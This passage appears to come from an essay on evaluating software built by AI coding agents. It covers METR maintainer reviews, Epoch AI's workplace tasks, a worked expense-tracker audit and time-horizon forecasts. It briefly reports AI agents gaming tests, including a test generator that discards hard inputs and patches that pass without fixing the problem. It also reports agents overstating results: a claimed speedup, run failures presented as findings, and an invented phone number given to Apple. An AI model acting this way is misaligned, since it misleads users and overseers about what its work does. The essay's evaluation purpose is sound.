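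Sometimes a requirement is clear but the program does not show whether it has met it. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs at set times, explains which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie does not report how it has read a line. To find out, the agent in Naziri and colleagues' study wrote 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then added the line it was testing. An error meant that cronie had read the line as another setting.

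Some inputs are also hard to generate. Random letters make a valid to-do item but almost never a valid C program, so a compiler would reject nearly all of them before reaching the code that matters. Agents can now write generators for such inputs, but they often add a shortcut that can let facades pass. The agent's PostgreSQL test discards any query that the server rejects, and its Clang test discards any program that does not compile. This avoids false alarms when the generator produces an invalid input. But an agent-built database that rejected every difficult query would pass, so an evaluator should count the rejected inputs and try them on a reference program.

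## What passing tests do not show

Most tests check whether a program produces the right result. They usually don't check whether it is fast enough, keeps users' data private, survives a crash and is easy to change. They also usually don't check whether it does the job people wanted it for, and a program can fail at that even if it meets all the other requirements. An evaluator can measure each of these.

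### Five more things to measure

For the to-do app, the measurements might look like this:

| Requirement | Measurement | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Speed under realistic load | Store 10,000 items, have 50 simulated users save at once, and find the time within which 95% of saves finish | A save takes a tenth of a second in the demo and 20 seconds here |
| Security | Log in as Ben and request one of Ana's private items by its address | The server sends the item |
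| Recovery from failure | Kill the server at random moments during saves, restart it, and look for every item the app had confirmed | An item marked "Saved" is gone, or the app no longer starts |
| Ease of change | Have a programmer who did not build the app add a priority field, and record the hours spent and the old tests that break | The job takes a week, or the Friday filter stops working |
| Fitness for the purpose | Have the people who wanted the app use it for their own work, and count how many still use it after two weeks | They go back to a paper list |

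The amount of data can affect speed as much as the number of users. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, give an example from the scheduling app Cal.com. Its function for finding free appointments took about six seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. The coding agent Devin replaced a slow nested loop, reported a time of 70 milliseconds, and added a test that failed if the function took more than two seconds. A maintainer suggested a limit of one second. Even that limit would pass code 14 times slower than Devin claimed, but it would catch a return of the original problem. The maintainers accepted the change after about an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

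Claimed speedups are worth measuring again. Qi and colleagues retested 30 changes that agents had written to make programs faster and that projects had accepted. Of these, 18 delivered what they promised, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the tests did not cover. The sample is small and includes only changes that also modified the tests, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Timing is also easy to get wrong. Qi and colleagues cite earlier research in which irrelevant details of a computer's setup changed which of two versions seemed faster. An evaluator should therefore run both versions many times on the same machine, in random order.

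Functional tests can miss security flaws because they mostly check that permitted actions work, not that forbidden ones are blocked. If Ben's screen never shows a link to Ana's item, clicking through the app will not reveal that the server would send it to him on request. Random testing is also less reassuring for security, because a fault that affects one request in a million hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker can search for that request and send it repeatedly.

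Killing the server during a save is a harsher test than restarting it between actions. Suppose the app saves by emptying its file and then writing the whole list again. A crash between those two steps loses every item. The gap may last only a few milliseconds, so the evaluator may need hundreds of attempts to hit it, or a way to pause the program at that point.

Ease of change is harder to study on a large scale, so researchers often count later repairs instead. They track *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers *merge* (accept) or reject. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) cites a finding that nearly a third of merged pull requests by agents later need bug fixes or refactoring (reorganizing the code). That figure means little without a human comparison, which *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) provides. Among 6,774 merged pull requests by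 agents, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the later fixes to it, so agents could usually still change their own code.

To judge whether a program fits its purpose, someone has to compare it with what the customer wanted. The Remote Labor Index uses this kind of comparison on real freelance projects, including web apps, architecture and video. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects. For the best agent at the benchmark's launch, the figure was 2.5%.

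### METR's reviews of code that passed its tests

METR has twice compared test results with a person's judgment of the same code. Its *Research Update*, from August 2025, used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not see the tests, passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's attempts and concluded that none could be merged as it stood.

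Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other problems with code quality. One also had missing or incorrect core functionality that the projects' tests had not caught. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

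Only four attempts passed the tests, so this result is compatible with about half of all such attempts being usable. METR also points out that both projects have unusually high standards and that its scaffold was basic. The time estimates are rough because the people who made them had not written the original code.

METR ran a larger study in March 2026 with four active maintainers of three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests whose automatic grader runs tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (changes to existing code) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI.

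Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their automatic grader scores before this adjustment, and 24.2 points below after it.

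These two gaps imply that about 57.6% of the models' patches passed the tests and 22.7% passed both the tests and the review. The adjustment raises the second figure to 33.4%. But a baseline from 47 patches is imprecise, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, in which case the adjusted gap is too large.

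METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. Some of the study's rules favored the models, since METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers not to demand new tests. The tasks were also small (the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average), so the results are weak evidence about whole programs.

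The 24-point gap may be out of date, because the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and METR does not appear to have repeated the study with models from 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) offers indirect evidence of progress. Early-2025 models had slowed experienced developers down, but newer ones seem to speed them up. METR now considers its method of measuring this effect unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left out some of their work.

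### Rejections for style and for function

A natural objection is that maintainers often reject working code because they dislike how it is written. If so, the gap would show that agents are untidy, and would be no evidence that their programs lack functional depth. The reasons for rejection in METR's two studies bear on this differently:

| Reason for rejection | Is it evidence about functional depth? |
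|---|---|
| The patch does not solve the problem, or has bugs | Yes |
| The patch solves the problem but breaks something else | Yes, because features have to work together |
| The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | No, but it can make later changes harder |
| Tests or documentation are missing | No, but faults become harder to find |

The objection is partly right. In the March study, Claude Opus 4 produced only a few more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because it often passed tests that the older model had failed and fell short only on code quality. The next improvement, from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models. But maintainers also found patches that passed the tests without solving the reported problem, and these became more common from Claude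 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet. The 24-point gap therefore includes both functional failures and complaints that would not matter to someone who just wants to run the program.

METR also applied a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' adjusted scores were still roughly half what the automatic grader gave them, so the gap is not explained by maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over small remaining problems. Even the lenient standard doesn't measure only whether the code works, because maintainers also consider code quality when they judge progress.

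Rejections in ordinary projects can have even less to do with whether the code works. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes proposed by AI agents. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among those that projects did not merge, but workflow and timing problems were also common. For example, a maintainer may close a working fix because someone else's arrived first.

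An evaluator who wants to measure functional depth should ask reviewers to record each reason for their judgment separately and describe how to reproduce any functional failure. Another person can then check the failure, and the evaluator can turn it into a test.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI measured fitness for purpose by giving models the work its own staff do. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

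For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded AI models' work against lists of what it expects from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to hand the task over to the model. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

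Work can look complete and still mislead its user. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A test that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report would have passed. In a separate design task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart too cluttered to communicate well.

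*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round from November. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the most important findings.

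No task was fully successful, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Most of the tasks are also not software development, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work such as coding. The results are therefore better evidence about agents' judgment and whether their work suits its purpose than about whether their programs work.

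### How far to trust a reviewer

Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written baseline patches, all of which their projects had once accepted, which is a reason not to rely on one person's verdict. The adjusted gap between tests and reviews also varied by project, from 18 points to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer in the study, so its figure may partly reflect that person's strictness.

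Acceptance in ordinary projects is an even less consistent measure. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Before any adjustment, maintainers in METR's study accepted only about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. The tasks, the projects and the amount of scrutiny all differ. Qi and colleagues cite research showing that most pull requests by agents get no human review at all.

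Qi and colleagues also compared merged speed improvements with rejected ones. The acceptance rate rose with an agent's track record in the project, from between 31% and 37% to 70%, and with the share of other agent pull requests that the project had merged before, from 33% to 84%. They found no such difference for tests or measurements. Trusting an agent that has done well before is reasonable, but it makes a merge only weak evidence about the particular change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, changes that later needed a fix looked much like the others when projects merged them, so reviewers may also have little evidence to judge by.

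Review is also slow. If each review takes 20 minutes, 296 patches take almost 100 hours, and these patches were small. Reading a 100,000-line program takes far longer, and the reviewer has to look again whenever an agent rewrites part of it. AI reviewers would be faster, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

To save time, an evaluator can have people review only a sample of the work and have a second person check only the disputed cases. Mixing in work of known quality shows how reliable the reviewers are. METR used human-written patches to measure how often maintainers rejected work that their projects had accepted. To measure the opposite error, the evaluator can plant a fault in a few programs, such as a Save button that stores nothing, and count how many of them the reviewers approve.

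## A full evaluation, step by step

Suppose a company with 40 employees asks an agent for an expense tracker. Employees enter expenses in a web interface, managers approve them, and the bookkeeper runs an export command that writes a month's expenses to a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open. The agent delivers the program for $45 in model usage and reports that every feature works and that all 64 of its tests pass. This example and its figures are invented.

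### Deciding in advance when to stop

Simple checks come first, because there is no point in measuring the speed of a program that won't start. Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) follow the same order in *WebUIProof* when they train models to build web pages, discarding obviously invalid pages before running more demanding interaction tests. This saves a lot of work, since 30 to 47% of the pages from the eight commercial models they tested, all now old, failed to build or display.

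The evaluator also writes down what would end the evaluation early, so that a result cannot influence the rule that judges it.

| Step | Person's time | Models and computing | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the features | 1 hour | $0 | The program doesn't offer something essential |
| 2. Build on a clean machine | 1 hour | $0 | The program won't start after an hour of repairs |
| 3. Try each feature once | 2 hours | $0 | An essential feature does nothing |
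| 4. Run end-to-end tests | 8 hours | $15 | Essential features pass under 90% of their tests |
| 5. Run held-out combinations | 4 hours | $5 | The export contains a wrong amount |
| 6. Disable key components | 2 hours | $0 | An essential feature is a facade |
| 7. Check the tests | 3 hours | $20 | Never, because weak tests call for better ones |
| 8. Test properties | 4 hours | $10 | The program loses or garbles an expense |
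| 9. Measure load | 2 hours | $10 | Saves take over two seconds |
| 10. Have people review a sample | 7 hours | $0 | A reviewer finds a security hole |

At $75 an hour, all ten steps cost $2,610, or 58 times what the agent cost. The first three cost $300.

### Listing, building and trying

The evaluator lists every feature mentioned in the README, on the screens, in the export command's help text and in the agent's report, then adds anything else the company requested. This gives 30 features. One of them, a warning about duplicate receipts, is in the company's request but missing from the program. The company marks ten features as essential, including approvals, monthly totals and the export. The duplicate warning isn't one of them, so the evaluation continues.

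A clean machine has only an operating system and the tools for the programming language. The agent's own machine may have had other software that the program relies on. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, call a dependency *hidden* if the program needs it but the agent never declared it, and *phantom* if the agent declared it but the program doesn't use it. The expense tracker has one hidden dependency, a library for handling dates, and won't start without it. The evaluator adds the line that declares the library and records that the program fails as delivered but starts after this one-line repair.

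This kind of failure is common. According to *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), 31.7% of agent-built projects failed to run with only the dependencies and instructions the agents supplied, even though the prompts had asked for complete ones. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a much lower failure rate in *WebCraftBench* with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. They could not deploy 9 of its 369 web apps, but those apps had no server or database to set up. Vangala and Malik see no meaningful improvement in how newer agents specify dependencies. Part of their evidence is that different agents rarely choose the same dependencies for the same task. This is weak evidence of error because two different lists can both work.

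Next, the evaluator uses each feature once, reloads the page and looks at the result. Of the 30 features, 25 work, including all the essential ones. Three buttons do nothing, one page shows an error, and the duplicate warning is missing, but the evaluation continues.

### Testing from outside

The evaluator writes four end-to-end tests for each feature on the list. The program passes 91 of the 120 tests, or 76%. It passes 38 of the 40 tests for essential features, which is enough to continue. If the evaluator had left out the five features that already failed, the pass rate would have been 91%. The evaluator should therefore complete the feature list before seeing any results, and count the tests for every feature on it.

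The agent has not seen the 20 tests that combine features, and the program passes only 11 of them. In one failed test, a manager approves a taxi fare of $120 and then corrects it to $12. The web page shows $12, but the exported file still shows $120 because the export reads a copy the program made at approval. Each feature had already passed its own tests.

A wrong amount in the export meets the rule for stopping. The evaluator continues because the company also wants a full list of faults to send back to the agent. If it only wanted to know whether it could use the program this month, it would have its answer after 16 hours of work and should skip the remaining 18.

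### Looking behind the results

The program is advertised as converting foreign expenses at the day's exchange rate. The evaluator disables three components, one at a time, and reruns the 102 tests that had passed after disabling each one. Without the database, 81 tests fail, and without the approval code, nine fail. Without the code that downloads exchange rates, all 102 still pass. The evaluator then enters €100 on two dates with different rates and gets the same number of dollars both times. The program uses one fixed rate, so the daily conversion is a facade. Daily conversion isn't essential for this company, which has few foreign expenses.

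To check the tests, the evaluator has a model make 30 mutants of the program, each of which breaks one requirement that the program now meets. The agent's 64 tests detect 14 of them, and the evaluator's tests detect 25. The agent's claim that its tests pass is true, but those tests miss most of these faults. One of the five mutants that the evaluator's tests miss leaves out expenses dated on the last day of a month. The evaluator writes six new tests, which detect all five, and the original program passes them.

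The property to test is that every expense appears in the export with the date, description and amount the user entered. A generator creates 2,000 expenses in dollars, and 104 of them come out wrong. Shrinking reduces the first failure to an expense whose description is a single comma. CSV files use commas to separate columns, and the program doesn't put quotation marks around a description that contains one, so "Lunch, client" pushes the amount into the wrong column. All 104 failures have this cause. The other 1,896 expenses are correct, so the failure rate for descriptions without commas is probably below 0.16%. The earlier tests missed the fault because they all used short descriptions such as "Taxi".

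### Load and people

If each employee enters ten expenses a month, the company will have 19,200 expenses after four years. With that many stored and 40 simulated users saving at once, 95% of saves finish within 0.6 seconds. The monthly summary takes 11 seconds to open, up from 0.3 seconds with 50 expenses stored. The rule for stopping covered only saves, so the slow page is added to the list of faults.

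Finally, a programmer reads 600 of the program's 9,000 lines, chosen because they control logins and approvals, and finds that any employee can see a colleague's receipt by changing a number in the page's address. The programmer chose the riskiest code, so this finding is weak evidence about the other 8,400 lines. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper uses the program to close a month with real receipts and discovers that the export has no column for sales tax. The company had forgotten to ask for one, so no test based on its request could have revealed the omission.

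### Comparing the methods

Builders can game any of these methods if it is the only one that counts. Tsai and colleagues saw a mild form of this in training. A model tended to make minimal pages that worked when they rewarded it only for passing interaction tests, and better-looking pages that did not reliably behave correctly when they rewarded only looks.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Facades it catches | Facades it misses | How to game it |
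|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature list | What should the program do? | The request and the program | Requested features that nobody built | Listed features with nothing behind them | Advertise features in vague terms |
| Clean build | Does it run elsewhere? | Source code and instructions | Demos that run only on the maker's machine | Programs that start but do little | Include a ready-made program |
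| Trying each feature | Does anything happen? | The running program | Dead controls | Canned responses | Display "Saved" without saving |
| End-to-end tests | Does each feature do its job? | A specification | Lost data and wrong results | Features that fail together | Fit the code to visible tests |
| Held-out combinations | Do features work together? | Tests the builder hasn't seen | Features built in isolation | Combinations nobody tried | Obtain the tests |
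| Reference program | Does it match a trusted program? | A program that does the same job | Wrong output on any input tried | Features the reference lacks | Pass requests to the reference |
| No-op ablation | Which code produces the result? | Source code and passing tests | Unused components | Components in use but faulty | Make the program call a component it doesn't need |
| Coverage and mutation score | Would the tests notice a fault? | Source code and many test runs | None directly, but it exposes empty tests | Features nobody built | Copy the program's current output into the tests |
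| Property-based tests | Does a rule hold for unusual inputs? | A rule and a generator | Stored answers | Anything the rule allows | Reject difficult inputs |
| Load test | Is it fast enough in real use? | Realistic amounts of data | Programs that cope only with sample data | Wrong answers that arrive quickly | Prepare answers to the timed requests |
| Human review | Would people accept and use it? | Time and expertise | Programs unfit for their purpose | Faults outside the sample | Polish what reviewers see first |

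### Why averages hide missing behavior

Averaging these results into one score can reward a facade. Some web benchmarks combine appearance and function this way. Pan and colleagues explain that Vision2Web's overall score for an interactive site is the mean of its visual and functional scores, so a site that matched the design perfectly but did nothing would get 50 out of 100. *InterWebCoder* (2026) reports that IWR-Bench gives function 70% of the weight and appearance 30%. IWR-Bench is also harder to exploit, because it judges appearance only at points in a workflow that the tester reaches.

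The same problem arises in indexes that rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that in an ordinary average, a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. A geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The OECD considers both averages unsuitable when gains on one goal should never make up for losses on another.

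Here is how four rules would treat three invented apps, with the expense tracker's share of passed combination tests as its score for behavior:

| | Looks | Behavior | Average | Geometric mean | Product | Behavior of at least 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished facade | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | No |
| Plain working app | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Expense tracker | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.52 | No |

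The average can't tell the facade from the plain working app. Only the minimum puts the plain app ahead of the expense tracker.

Offsetting affects real rankings too. Liu and colleagues scored 17 models' web apps for looks, usability and how well they met the request. GPT-5.6 Sol came second overall because it was far ahead on looks, although it was sixth for usability and eighth for meeting the request. They had already rescaled the scores to keep looks from dominating. On the original scales, the models' average scores for looks differed by up to 26.8 points, but the share of functional requirements they met differed by only 10.4, so a simple average would have given looks even more influence. Looks were also a poor guide to an individual app's usability, with a correlation of only 0.36.

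People also sometimes favor polish over function. In 50 comparisons where *WebCraftBench* rated one app well above the other, human raters disagreed once, choosing a polished game that crashed when played over a plainer Sudoku that worked.

### Products, minimums and profiles

Multiplying scores gives missing behavior more weight. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for long AI-generated videos, multiplies completeness *C* by a factor *F* for quality and process, where both are between 0 and 1:

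S = 100 × C × F

Since *F* is never more than 1, the score can't exceed 100*C*. A video that is only a tenth complete but otherwise perfect (*C* = 0.1, *F* = 1) scores 10. It would score 55 with an average and 32 with a geometric mean. *VISTA*'s joint score also uses products, calculated separately for each control. Averaging *VISTA*'s placement and behavior scores would rank GPT-6 Astra just above Claude Opus 4.8 on web apps, but the joint score ranks it below.

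Multiplying scores has weaknesses too. A high score on one measure can still partly offset a low score on another, since 0.9 × 0.5 gives the same result whichever score is for looks. The product also shrinks as an evaluator adds measures, so an app that scores 0.9 on each of ten measures ends up with about 0.35.

A minimum stops a high score on one measure from making up for a failing score on another, but it treats a near miss like a complete failure, and luck can decide the result when there are few tests. Suppose an app would pass 90% of all possible combination tests. If the evaluator runs 20 of them and requires 18 passes, the app will fail about a third of the time. Like the weights in an average, minimums are judgments about what matters, so the company should set them before it sees the results.

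A *profile* reports each result separately. For the expense tracker, it would list 25 of 30 features working, 76% of end-to-end tests passed, 55% of combinations passed, an export that garbles commas, an 11-second summary page and a security hole. A profile takes longer to read than a single score, but readers with different needs can use it. Someone who works alone can ignore the security hole between colleagues but not the garbled export. Minimums are best for deciding whether to use a program, and any single score used to rank several programs should be accompanied by a profile.

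### The case for a few long tasks

The steps above evaluate a finished program, but many people also want to know what a demonstration reveals about the agent that made it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for studying a small number of long, messy, real-world tasks in depth. People may help the agent past obstacles, and the evaluators read logs of what the agent did instead of relying on one score.

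They begin with the weaknesses of benchmarks. Any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically can also be trained for, so scores can overstate what agents can do elsewhere. Scores can also understate ability, because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block bots) may stop an agent that could have done the rest of the task. Cost is another limit, since nobody can afford to repeat a $20,000 project like Anthropic's C compiler hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning of abilities that will soon be widespread, and for that purpose, what an agent can do under good conditions matters more than its average performance.

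In the first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The process cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision.

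People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own safeguards or a software crash, and the fifth came when the agent could not find login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a platform's approval is only a rough sign of quality. Apple raised no substantial objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

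### What one run cannot establish

A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it will. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. If its makers publish only that success, readers can't distinguish it from an agent that always succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) therefore recommends reporting two figures for *k* attempts: the chance that at least one succeeds and the chance that all do. For an agent that succeeds half the time, these are 87.5% and 12.5% over three attempts.

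A single run is even less useful for comparing agents. In 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the same paper found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt counted. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated its web app evaluation three times. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each had a standard deviation of about 0.025, far more than the 0.001 difference between the two models.

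*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent to tell apart the agents it tested on one model. The App Store experiment cost $1,000 a run. At that price, running two agents 39 times each would cost $78,000. Other tasks will need different numbers of runs, but Kapoor and colleagues agree that evaluations like theirs cannot rank models.

### What a published demonstration should disclose

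| Disclose | For the invented expense tracker |
|---|---|
| The claim | An agent can build an expense tracker for a small company from a two-page request |
| Human intervention | A person restarted a crashed machine once, and chose between two database designs when the agent asked |
| Number of attempts | Three, of which the first two never produced a working login |
| Cost | $45 for the successful attempt, $118 for all three, and six hours of a person's time |
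| Logs | Every message and command from all three attempts, with passwords removed |
| Code | The exact version shown, with its tests and build instructions |

Kapoor and colleagues recommend disclosing the claim, the interventions, the logs and the cost. They think people disagreed so sharply about Cursor's browser and Anthropic's compiler partly because it was unclear what the projects were meant to show. Both were good evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that the software was ready for use. Records of human help need similar precision because the type of help matters. In the table, restarting a machine doesn't diminish the agent's achievement, but choosing the database design might.

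The number of attempts and the code need more emphasis than Kapoor and colleagues give them. They suggest reporting success rates over many attempts where feasible, but their recommendations don't include releasing the code. Without the code, an outsider can't do a clean build, disable components or make mutants. Google disclosed neither the code nor the number of attempts for its operating system. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026) similarly argues that evaluations themselves are harder to scrutinize when their methods, code and data are private. A company that can't release its code could still let an independent evaluator test it and publish the results.

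Kapoor and colleagues also advise evaluators to rehearse the experiment first and to monitor the agent while it works. Monitoring might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it. The researchers did two rehearsals, which stopped before submitting an app, and reported both. Rehearsals can make it unclear how many attempts were made. If a team improves the agent's instructions after each of five failed rehearsals and then succeeds, "one attempt" is technically accurate, but readers also need to know about the five failures and what the team changed after each.

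## What demos do to capability forecasts

A team that publishes one success and leaves out five failed rehearsals can mislead forecasters as well as users. Many people use demos to predict what AI will be able to do in a few years, and each step can introduce errors. The maker picks the best run. Viewers see a program that looks finished and infer that it works, and often that the agent could build similar programs on request. Forecasters then add this ability to a trend and extend the trend, even if the program was a facade and the agent lacks the ability.

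### How far one demo should move a belief

Suppose working programs yield an impressive demo 90% of the time and facades 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a viewer who sees an impressive demo should multiply the odds that the program works by the ratio of the two rates:

new odds = old odds × (0.90 / 0.60) = old odds × 1.5

A viewer who gave the program a 20% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4, should raise those odds to 1.5 to 4 after the demo, or about 27%. A viewer who started at 50% should move to 60%. These changes are small because facades produce impressive demos so often.

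Selection weakens the evidence further. If the maker records five independent demos and publishes the best, even a facade has a 99% chance of yielding at least one impressive recording. The table compares this with other evidence, using invented rates throughout:

| What the viewer learns | Chance if the program works | Chance if it is a facade | Odds multiply by | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
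| One demo, and it is impressive | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The best of five demos is impressive | Over 99.9% | 99% | 1.01 | 20% |
| One demo, and it is unimpressive | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| An outsider's entries survive a reload | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |

A viewer who doesn't know how many recordings the maker threw away can't tell whether the first or the second row applies.

### Willison's browser prediction

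In January 2026, Willison (2026) predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI assistance, and that this wouldn't be surprising. He called the existing conformance suites, which test whether a browser follows web standards, the "cheat code" that would make this possible.

Cursor announced FastRender soon afterwards. Willison compiled it, opened some pages and wrote on January 19 that he "may have been off by three years". FastRender's quality was roughly what he had in mind for 2029, though he did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon.

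Eight days later, Willison revised his prediction again because of the small browser built by one person and one agent. He had assumed that a browser would take an elaborate system of many agents and millions of lines of code, but this one took three days and 20,000 lines. He kept the 2029 date but made the target harder, and now expects a small team using AI to have built a "production-grade" browser by then.

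Willison ran both programs himself, so the demos that changed his forecast had been checked. But his first revision depends on what "full" meant. FastRender had JavaScript switched off, and many people would say that a full browser has to run it. His second revision has good evidence on how much it takes to build a basic browser, which was far less than he had thought. But neither project gives much evidence about security, speed on demanding sites or years of maintenance, all of which a production browser needs. To forecast a production-grade browser from these two, he has to assume that AI will keep improving quickly.

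### METR's time horizons

Formal forecasts often start from a measurement instead of a demo, most commonly METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

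To measure this, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task, checks the runs for reward hacking, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* the 50% horizon and *b* how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

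Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

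METR published a new round of results in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

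Forecasters care most about the *doubling time*, the time it takes for the horizon to double. Cotra puts it at a little over six months from 2019 through 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the current figure at 4 to 4.5 months.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts or from estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

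The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this range, where longer tasks were barely harder, and the leading models are now past it.

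### Whose forecasts demos have changed

There is little evidence on whether demos shift expert or public forecasts more widely. Most of it comes from forecasters who explain their own revisions, and they usually mention demos alongside other reasons.

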